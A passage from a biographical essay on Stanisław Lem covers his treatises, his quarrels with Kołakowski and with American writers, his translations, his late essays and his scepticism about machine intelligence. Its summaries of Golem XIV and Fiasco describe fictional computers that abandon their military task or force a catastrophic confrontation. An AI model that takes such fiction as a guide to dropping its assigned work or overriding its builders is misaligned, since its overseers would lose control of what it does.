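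By the second edition of *Dialogs*, in 1972, Lem was more reserved. In the new preface he traced the book to his "captivation with cybernetics", and he called one of the added essays "Losing Illusions". He conceded that he had not managed to bring computing, genetics, brain research and related fields into one coherent picture. Engineers had also found it far easier to build computers than to imitate a brain. But he stood by his criticism of central planning, and added that when a plan is physically impossible, managers use their private connections to decide which parts to carry out.

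### Kołakowski's review and Lem's reply

Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* reports that the *Summa* was, by Lem's own admission, a commercial and critical failure. It did receive one prominent review, by the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, when the literary monthly *Twórczość* made it book of the month in November 1964. Lem later supposed that acquaintances like Kołakowski had encouraged his own "armchair philosophizing".

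Kołakowski admired the book's intellectual range but made fun of its distance from Polish life, in which people dreamed of lifts that worked for weeks at a time and razor blades that shaved. He complained that Lem mixed information with fantasy until the reader could not separate them. His main objection was that Lem reduced people's metaphysical needs to physiology and cybernetics. He called Lem a brilliant ideologist of technocracy, convinced that every real human problem had a technical solution.

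Lem answered in 1965, in a discussion of the book in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne*. He said he was an ideologist of technology only in the sense that a man alone in a dinghy at sea believes in oars and sails. But in later editions he dropped a chapter on art that Kołakowski had criticised severely.

Lem returned to his quarrel with Kołakowski in 1991 with an article called "Thirty Years Later". By then virtual reality existed, and Lem quoted long passages from the *Summa* to show that he had described it in the chapter on phantomatics, which Kołakowski had taken for pure fiction. He accused Kołakowski of treating philosophy as infallible and never bothering to learn what technology had achieved. Kołakowski replied that he had often mocked the idea that philosophy is infallible, that he remembered his review as mostly praise, and that Lem had the vanity of a neglected prophet.

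The new headsets showed that Lem had been right to take artificial realities seriously, but they had no bearing on Kołakowski's main point, which was about whether technology can satisfy a metaphysical need. Lem also tempered his triumph in the 1990s, when he wrote that the virtual reality of the day was to his phantomatics what a steam-driven three-wheeler of 1769 was to a new Mercedes.

### The treatises as fiction

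In 1968, Lem published two books about the limits of knowledge. In the treatise *The Philosophy of Chance*, he first argued that a book's meaning and standing depend partly on accidents in how readers receive it, then applied the idea of chance to the evolution of life, culture and the cosmos. In the novel *His Master's Voice*, a mathematician named Hogarth joins a secret American project to decode what seems to be a message from space. The military hopes for a weapon, but the scientists fail to find one. Hogarth concludes that the senders made the message impossible to misuse. The critic Irina Rodnianskaia, in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (1986), observes that his anguished last words seem to betray this faith.

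*His Master's Voice* has little action and a great deal of reflection. Lem said that some scientific problems would not fit into an ordinary plot, and he turned to shorter forms. *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971) consists mainly of reviews of nonexistent books, including Professor Kouska's books on the improbability of his own birth. In another, "Non Serviam", a Professor Dobb creates conscious beings who live entirely inside a computer. Dobb follows their debate about whether they owe their maker any love or service, knowing that he will one day have to switch them off.

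Lem had tried out this situation in the *Summa*, where he imagined an engineer who builds a world with a real afterlife. Its inhabitants could believe in the afterlife but never prove it, because proof would turn their faith into knowledge. Lem uses the idea to make a point about logic in the treatise, but in "Non Serviam" the reader knows what the inhabitants cannot and has to judge Dobb.

Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973, in the collection *Imaginary Magnitude*, and the complete book in 1981. Golem is a supercomputer that the American military built to plan its wars, but it loses interest in strategy and starts lecturing scientists. It tells them that in evolution, organisms are only a means by which the genetic code passes itself on, and that human beings will have to give up their bodies and their present nature if they want to develop their intelligence further. The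 second lecture is about Golem itself and about higher levels of intelligence that a mind can reach only by ceasing to be what it was. Afterwards Golem falls silent, and its builders do not know why.

Golem is the kind of machine Lem called for in the *Summa*, one that can think where scientists no longer can. In the treatise he asked whether people could build such a machine and use its results. In the story they have built it, but they cannot keep it at its job or follow its thinking. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that he put some faith in Golem's ideas because they extended real successes in computing, but that readers should take them with a grain of salt. He said that Golem was only supposing, and that he himself "merely supposed" about Golem's suppositions.

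### Large editions in the East, a reputation in the West

Lem's first foreign readers were in the Soviet bloc, above all in the Soviet Union and East Germany, where his fiction was already popular in the 1950s. East German and Polish film-makers adapted *The Astronauts* in 1960. According to SF Encyclopedia, he was immensely popular in the Soviet Union and had a liberating influence on other science fiction writers. The *Summa* appeared in Russian in 1968, and Andrei Tarkovsky's Soviet film of *Solaris* won the Grand Prix at Cannes in 1972. Lem disliked the film, complaining that Tarkovsky had made *Crime and Punishment* instead of *Solaris*.

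West German and American readers began to notice Lem in the late 1960s. Franz Rottensteiner, an Austrian critic, was his agent in the West and also edited *Microworlds*, the English collection of his essays. West German readers liked Lem's most difficult work as well as his adventure stories. The *Summa* came out in German in 1974, and publishers had reprinted it four times by 1986. In 1981 the Frankfurt publisher Suhrkamp issued Lem's review of an imaginary history of genocide as a separate book.

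English readers had to wait longer and at first got worse texts. The 1970 *Solaris* was translated from a French translation, and the 1973 *Invincible* from a German one. Direct translations from the Polish followed only in 2011 and 2020. The American translator Michael Kandel changed Lem's standing in English with his versions of *The Futurological Congress* and *The Cyberiad* for Seabury Press in 1974. *The Cyberiad* is a set of comic fables about two robot inventors, full of puns and made-up words. Lem considered Kandel and his German translator, Irmtraud Zimmermann-Göllheim, the best he had. He said she stayed remarkably close to the Polish, while Kandel took liberties and replaced what he could not keep with English equivalents. In *The New York Times Book Review*, the critic Theodore Solotaroff called Lem "a major writer".

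The order in which Lem's books appeared in translation gave English-speaking critics an odd picture of him. *A Perfect Vacuum* came out in English seven years after the Polish original, *His Master's Voice* after fifteen, and the full *Summa* only in 2013. Lem complained that the critics' reviews were snapshots of small parts of a panorama, and that some drew conclusions from phrases his translators had invented.

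He also told Csicsery-Ronay that Poland had never really discovered him. For twenty years, he said, Polish critics treated him as a second-rate author of adventure stories for the young, and respect came only as the foreign editions multiplied. One leading professor of Polish literature confided to Lem's wife that he could write about Lem as a man but had nothing to say about his books. The complaint is fair to many literary critics, but less so to Poland as a whole. Both *Twórczość* and *Studia Filozoficzne* took the *Summa* seriously within months of its publication, when few people in the West had heard of Lem.

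The usual figure for Lem's worldwide sales is 45 million copies. Lem.pl has two lower figures, 27 million in an essay by the critic Jerzy Jarzębski and more than 35 million in its FAQ, which may be older counts. More importantly, Rottensteiner, who had sold the rights, cautioned that most of the large editions were due to special publishing conditions in Poland, the Soviet Union and East Germany, and that Lem had been a real success with both critics and buyers only in West Germany.

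State publishers in those countries fixed the print runs, kept books cheap and let in few Western competitors, so a total that consists largely of their editions cannot be compared with the sales of an American bestseller. Lem's influence on Soviet writers suggests that the books still found a large and attentive public there. But the total is a poor guide to his popularity in English, where he had admiring critics and a modest readership. Steven Soderbergh's Hollywood film *Solaris* (2002), which concentrates on Kelvin and his wife, brought him a wider audience late in his life. Lem remarked that he had not called the book "Love in Outer Space". Ari Folman's *The Congress* (2013), a loose adaptation of *The Futurological Congress*, appeared after his death.

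### Quarrels with American writers

The Science Fiction Writers of America made Lem an honorary member in 1973. He had already published *Science Fiction and Futurology* (1970), a long study in which he accused English-language science fiction of wasting its best ideas on gimmicks and disguised fairy tales. He repeated such opinions in articles that American writers could read. Some, including the novelist Philip José Farmer, were furious, and the association withdrew the honour. Ursula K. Le Guin and others protested. The association then offered Lem ordinary membership, which he refused in 1976.

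The association said that honorary membership was for writers who did not qualify for ordinary membership, and that Lem, with several books out in the United States, now qualified. J. Madison Davis, in a book on Lem quoted by Lem.pl, attributes the removal to anger at Lem's criticism. The rule would explain why the association offered him ordinary membership, but not the timing, since he already had American editions when he received the honour. Most probably the members who wanted him out found a rule that allowed it. Lem said that his views had been no secret in 1973 and that he bore no grudge, though the affair had not increased his respect for science fiction writers.

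The American novelist Philip K. Dick went much further, writing to the FBI on 2 September 1974 that Lem was "probably a composite committee rather than an individual", because Lem wrote in several styles and seemed to know foreign languages only some of the time. Dick believed that this committee in Kraków was working through Rottensteiner and several Marxist critics to gain control of opinion about American science fiction, though Lem never belonged to the Communist Party.

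Lem.pl, which reproduces the letter, attributes it to illness, most probably schizophrenia. That is a guess, and the letter suggests a more ordinary motive. Dick complained of Lem's "crude, insulting and downright ignorant attacks" on American writers and counted himself among those Lem had alienated. Professional resentment would explain why Dick targeted Lem, but it hardly explains his claim about a committee. Lem thought more highly of Dick than of any other American in the field. In 1975 he published an essay about him in English, "Philip K. Dick: A Visionary Among the Charlatans".

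## From fiction to essays, honours and last years, 1982–2006

In December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on Poland to suppress Solidarity, the independent trade union. Martial law cut Lem off from his publishers abroad. Siegfried Unseld, the head of Suhrkamp, helped him get a one-year fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study in West Berlin, and he left Poland in 1982. According to *Stanisław Lem* (2003), by the philosopher Paweł Okołowski, the authorities made Lem's wife and their son Tomasz, born in 1968, wait half a year to join him.

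Lem had already supported the Polish opposition cautiously. In the 1970s he began writing for *Kultura*, an émigré journal in Paris that was banned in Poland, and signed himself "Chochoł", the name of a straw figure in a Polish play. From Berlin he wrote for it as "P. Znawca", roughly "Mr Expert". Over the same years he accepted a State Prize and the Order of the Banner of Labour from the government. When rumours spread in 1982 that he had "chosen freedom", the usual phrase for defecting, he told the newspaper *Die Welt* that he was still a Polish citizen.

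Lem took at least one risk under his own name when he and the historian Władysław Bartoszewski published an open letter in a Berlin newspaper. It defended Lem's closest friend, the novelist Jan Józef Szczepański, whom the Polish authorities were harassing. Lem had a good deal to lose, since his books were still published in Poland and he wanted to be able to return.

In 1983 the family moved to Vienna at the invitation of an Austrian literary institute. They stayed for five years and never felt at home as emigrants. Lem was often ill and had several operations. In the autumn of 1988 he and his wife returned to Kraków and built a new house, while their son Tomasz went to Princeton to study physics.

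### The last novels

*Observation on the Spot* came out in 1982, the year Lem left Poland. His space traveller Ijon Tichy visits a planet with two rival powers, the dictatorship of Kurdlandia, where people live inside giant animals, and permissive Luzania, where invisible devices throughout the surroundings make it impossible to hurt anyone. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski, interviewed in Academia's *Lem's Vision* (2017), picks out a scene in a sandpit. Some children try to torment the smallest, but the sand they throw never reaches his face and the toy spade falls apart when they hit him. They go home crying and he carries on playing. The devices prevent the harm without making the bullies any kinder.

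*Peace on Earth* and *Fiasco* both appeared in Polish in 1987. Some lists date them to 1984 and 1986, which are probably the years Lem finished them or the dates of foreign editions. In *Peace on Earth*, the great powers have moved their arms race to the Moon, where machines develop new weapons by themselves, and nobody on Earth knows what those weapons are. Tichy goes to find out and returns with the two halves of his brain cut off from each other, so the half that controls speech cannot access the other half's memories.

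*Fiasco* grew out of a story Lem had written in the Stalinist years. A ship from Earth reaches a planet whose inhabitants want to be left alone. The crew cannot simply leave, because the expedition has cost a fortune and its backers are paying for success. In Jarzębski's reading, the ship's computer, called GOD, then sets out to force and win a confrontation, which ends in catastrophe. The computer is supremely rational, but people built every part of its reasoning, so it cannot judge the aliens objectively. The most sensible person on board is a monk, who sees that the humans should not persist where nobody wants them. The scientists in *Solaris* also fail to understand an alien mind, but the crew of *Fiasco* do far more damage.

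### Why he stopped writing fiction

Lem gave different dates for when he stopped writing fiction. In the summer of 1996 he told his future biographer Orliński that he had written none since 1987, apart from an occasional short story when people pressed him. He later told Ivan Finotti, in an interview for a Brazilian newspaper, that he had stopped in 1989. The earlier date fits his list of publications better.

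He also gave several reasons. The best known is that some of his old ideas had come true. He told Finotti that this had made it harder to invent more, though he still had plenty of ideas. He compared himself to the sorcerer's apprentice, with the demons already loose.

In 1992 he had given a gloomier explanation in an article called "Why I Fell Silent", which the Czech philosopher Radim Brázda discusses alongside Lem's other statements on the subject in *Kybernétův skeptický stín* (2021). Lem wrote that his efforts felt futile, since his opinions influenced no decisions. He also kept finding himself on both sides of a question. He opposed censorship but would have accepted it for certain texts, and he rejected both abortion and an unconditional ban on it. His own predictions gave him little pleasure. He had imagined that people would use phantomatics to visit great moments in history, but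 when virtual reality arrived, the first uses he saw were sex and brutality.

If Lem had finished *Fiasco* by 1986 or 1987, neither the fall of communism nor virtual reality can have made him stop writing fiction, though they may well have kept him from starting again. The same is true of the film *Independence Day*, in which aliens kill most of humanity. Lem told Orliński that such things disgusted him so much that he had got off the tram of science fiction at the stop marked essays, but the film did not come out until 1996.

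A simpler explanation is that Lem had run out of new things to say in the genre, and some of his own remarks support it. In a note to his readers dated 1973, he said he could no longer write books like *Solaris* because the world was changing too fast for him to sort the important news from the rest. He called this condition "future shock", after the 1970 book by the American writer Alvin Toffler. His main theme was how people act when they meet something they cannot understand. If he had nothing new to say about it, he thought silence more honest than another book that would sell. In 2005 he said that fewer and fewer of his ideas had seemed worth trying out.

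Lem published four more novels after the 1973 note, so those doubts did not immediately stop him writing fiction. But he had them long before the events he later blamed, and *Fiasco* took his theme about as far as it could go. By then he was also in his mid-sixties and in poor health.

The end of censorship probably mattered too, although Lem did not list it among his reasons. He told Orliński that much of his humour had been camouflage. In one tale, a monster eats the members of an orchestra one by one while the others pretend not to notice, and Lem added a second, harmless story to help it past the censor. He also took what he called "microrevenges" in his fiction. Wilhelm Eeney, the CIA man who supervises the scientists in *His Master's Voice*, was a portrait of Janusz Wilhelmi, an official in charge of Polish culture, but nobody recognised him. After 1989 Lem could write in a newspaper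 column what he thought of politicians.

### A columnist without a computer

From 1992 he wrote a column in *Tygodnik Powszechny*, the Catholic weekly that had printed his early stories. He broke off the column with "Why I Fell Silent" but resumed it about two years later, and in a survey published in January 1997 readers named it their favourite. That spring he broke with the paper after it criticised a piece in which he argued that people who cannot save the starving have no right to forbid abortion. He later returned and wrote for it until the end of his life.

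He also wrote longer essays for the monthly *Odra*, some of which he collected in *Sex Wars* (1996). His series for the Polish edition of *PC Magazine* makes up *The Secret of the Chinese Room* (1996) and *The Megabit Bomb* (1999). According to Okołowski, Lem dictated *Blink of an Eye* (2000) to his secretary because he could no longer write by himself, although the book is sometimes listed as a third collection of the *PC Magazine* pieces.

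Lem did not own a computer while he was writing for *PC Magazine*. He told Orliński that power cuts were frequent in his neighbourhood, and that he had been used to typewriters since his father gave him an Underwood when he was twelve. He added that no one had invented a machine that could write a book in place of a writer, and that probably no one ever would.

The essays are much darker than the *Summa*. In 1964 Lem disputed the view that technology does more harm than good and makes people prisoners of what they have built. Okołowski shows that by the 1990s he held this view himself. He still thought that technology drove the rest of civilisation, but he no longer thought it morally neutral. As Okołowski reconstructs Lem's argument, customs and beliefs, helped by scarcity, used to restrain people's worst impulses. Technology removes the scarcity and weakens the customs, so people act on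 selfish impulses with increasingly powerful tools.

Lem supported this with an argument from physics. He said it is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to kill than to bring to life, because of the "arrow of entropy", the physical world's tendency towards disorder. He added that there are more ways of doing evil than good. In his example, there is only one way to give alms, but a murderer has a whole range of horrors to choose from.

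The first point is true of buildings and bodies, and it explains why a few people with explosives can do so much damage, but it does not show that most people will use technology badly. Nor does the number of possible cruelties show how often people commit them. Lem's pessimism rested more on what he saw around him. Jarzębski recalls that Lem had met Soviet scientists who seemed ready to sacrifice themselves for the truth, and that he was deeply unhappy about plagiarism and faked results among later researchers.

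Lem also changed his mind about autoevolution. Okołowski says Lem came to see genetic engineering as the greatest threat to humanity, because human biology was culture's last remaining support. Lem had already made this argument in a 1970 essay, so age alone does not explain the change.

Lem called himself an "optisemist". Okołowski takes this to mean that he saw humanity heading for an abyss and still believed in scientific civilisation, though no longer in people. Lem used the word in an interview with Łukasz Maciejewski, in *Reality Is More Interesting*, to describe a reality that neither optimism nor pessimism fits.

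Many readers found the essays too bleak and, according to Jarzębski, dismissed them because Lem kept repeating the same warnings and humanity kept surviving. Jarzębski himself thinks many of the warnings have proved justified, and notes that some people credit Lem with the idea of hybrid warfare. Lem did not regard such warnings as forecasts. He compared predicting history to predicting a game of chess in which either player may at any moment pull out a knife or break the board over the other's head. He could only describe how one discovery might change things.

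### Against the internet

Lem disliked the internet from early on. He told Orliński in 1996 that it was supposed to connect universities and let them exchange data quickly, but people mostly used it to exchange erotic pictures. He said he was no enemy of pornography and that his experience of obstetrics had left him hard to shock. He was troubled that this invention, like others, was being used for something other than its intended purpose. The Americans had sent Stinger missiles to Afghanistan for use against Soviet helicopters, and now feared that someone would fire them at airliners.

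He also thought that people could be too well informed, and that anyone with a satellite dish would soon conclude that nothing happened in the world except rape and murder. This was a new version of an old worry, and the title of *The Megabit Bomb* recalls the *Summa*. In the 1960s he had hoped that machines would relieve scientists. Now machines were adding to the flood of information, and he asked Finotti who would separate the valuable from the nonsense. He summed up the problem as "Lem's Law": nobody reads; anyone who does read doesn't understand; and anyone who reads and understands immediately forgets.

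Lem did not use the internet, and his son ran his website, so his account of what people did online was second-hand. His complaint about sorting is stronger because it does not depend on what they were looking at. In 2005 he said that he had cancelled his subscription to the journal *Science* because it gave him "information constipation", and that he relied on his secretary and his son to filter out the debris.

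### What a machine understands

*The Secret of the Chinese Room* takes its title from a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the answers it gives and passes them back. The people outside think he is fluent, although he has not understood a word. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise give all the right answers by following a program and still understand nothing.

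Lem knew this debate well. In the early 1980s Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett had included his stories in *The Mind's I*, an anthology about consciousness, alongside texts by Searle and Alan Turing. Lem admired Hofstadter but was irritated to find ideas in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that seemed to him like his own earlier ones.

Lem was also interested in how a machine might handle language. In his conversations with Bereś he praised the Soviet mathematician Vasily Nalimov, who treated a word's meaning as a spread of probabilities that shifts with context. A foreigner can learn the word and still attach different probabilities to it. Brázda reports that Lem expected this approach to explain things that strictly logical theories of language could not, such as computer translation and poetry. The approach resembles the principle behind today's language models.

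By 2005 he sounded much more sceptical about machine intelligence. In *Braces are also intelligent*, an interview with Joscha Remus (2005) for the German magazine *Zeit Wissen*, he said that human intelligence is general and adaptable, while machines have only "a highly specialized aspect of intelligence" and could not get a quarter of the way to ours. He compared chess computers to people who can calculate at great speed but are otherwise stupid. These remarks were less sweeping than the usual summary of his interviews that year, which is that he considered truly intelligent robots neither desirable nor possible.

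He also thought that human intelligence needed a body. He said that people speak with their whole bodies, which a careful listener can hear even over the telephone, and he doubted that a machine could ever do the same. In his view, Honda's walking robot ASIMO could say a few words but understood "positively nothing", and such robots were really only gramophones. Since manufacturers called vacuum cleaners intelligent, Lem said that his braces were intelligent too, because they adjusted to the wearer's height. He did not say whether intelligent robots were desirable, only that people would do better to become intelligent themselves. He described his own robot stories as poetic licence.

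That view differs greatly from the *Summa*, which Lem.pl credits with foreseeing a rapid development of "thinking machines". But the two positions are not complete opposites. The intelligence amplifier that Lem proposed in 1964 did not have to resemble a person, and his Golem had no body either. By 2005, after what he called a huge library of failed attempts, he no longer expected anyone to build such a machine.

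Lem was wrong that machines would have only narrow, specialised abilities. By late 2026, AI systems without bodies can converse on almost any subject, write large computer programs and prove famous open conjectures. Lem said that the robot ASIMO had no understanding, and people still disagree about whether these AI systems have any.

### Honours

Communist Poland gave Lem the State Prize, first class, in 1976 for his literary work. In 1986, while living in Vienna, he received the 1985 Austrian State Prize for European Literature, which recognises a writer's work as a whole. He received Austria's Franz Kafka Prize in 1991 and the Order of the White Eagle, Poland's highest decoration, in 1996.

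Lem received his first honorary doctorate in 1981 from the technical university in Wrocław, more than forty years after the Lwów Polytechnic had turned him away. Opole and the Jagiellonian University gave him honorary doctorates in 1998, and Bielefeld in Germany did so in 2003. He also received one from Lviv in 1998, which some lists attribute to Lviv University but Okołowski attributes to the city's medical university. If Okołowski is right, the degree came from the school where Lem had begun studying medicine, a subject in which he later refused to sit his final examinations.

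The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Chernykh discovered the asteroid 3836 Lem in 1979, and the International Astronomical Union named it after Lem in 1992. Lists of Lem's honours often use the earlier date. Okołowski says that Lem was nominated several times for the Nobel Prize in Literature. The Swedish Academy keeps nominations secret for fifty years, so most of these cannot be checked yet.

### Last years

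In old age Lem gave up television and read almost nothing but new scientific literature. He told an interviewer that he had nothing more precious than time, and that killing it was like killing one's wife or child. He kept writing about politics, and his last columns attacked Vladimir Putin, George W. Bush and the Polish nationalist parties.

When Remus visited Lem in 2005, a toy perpetual motion machine stood behind Lem's chair. It was a gift from his secretary and ran on a small battery. Lem said he was very superstitious and would live as long as it kept moving, so the secretary had to change the battery secretly at night. He added that there was a large supply of batteries in the cupboard and nobody needed to worry.

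He died of heart failure in a Kraków hospital on 27 March 2006, aged 84, and was buried in the city's Salwator Cemetery. In late 2020 Poland's lower house of parliament, the Sejm, declared 2021, the centenary of his birth, the Year of Stanisław Lem.
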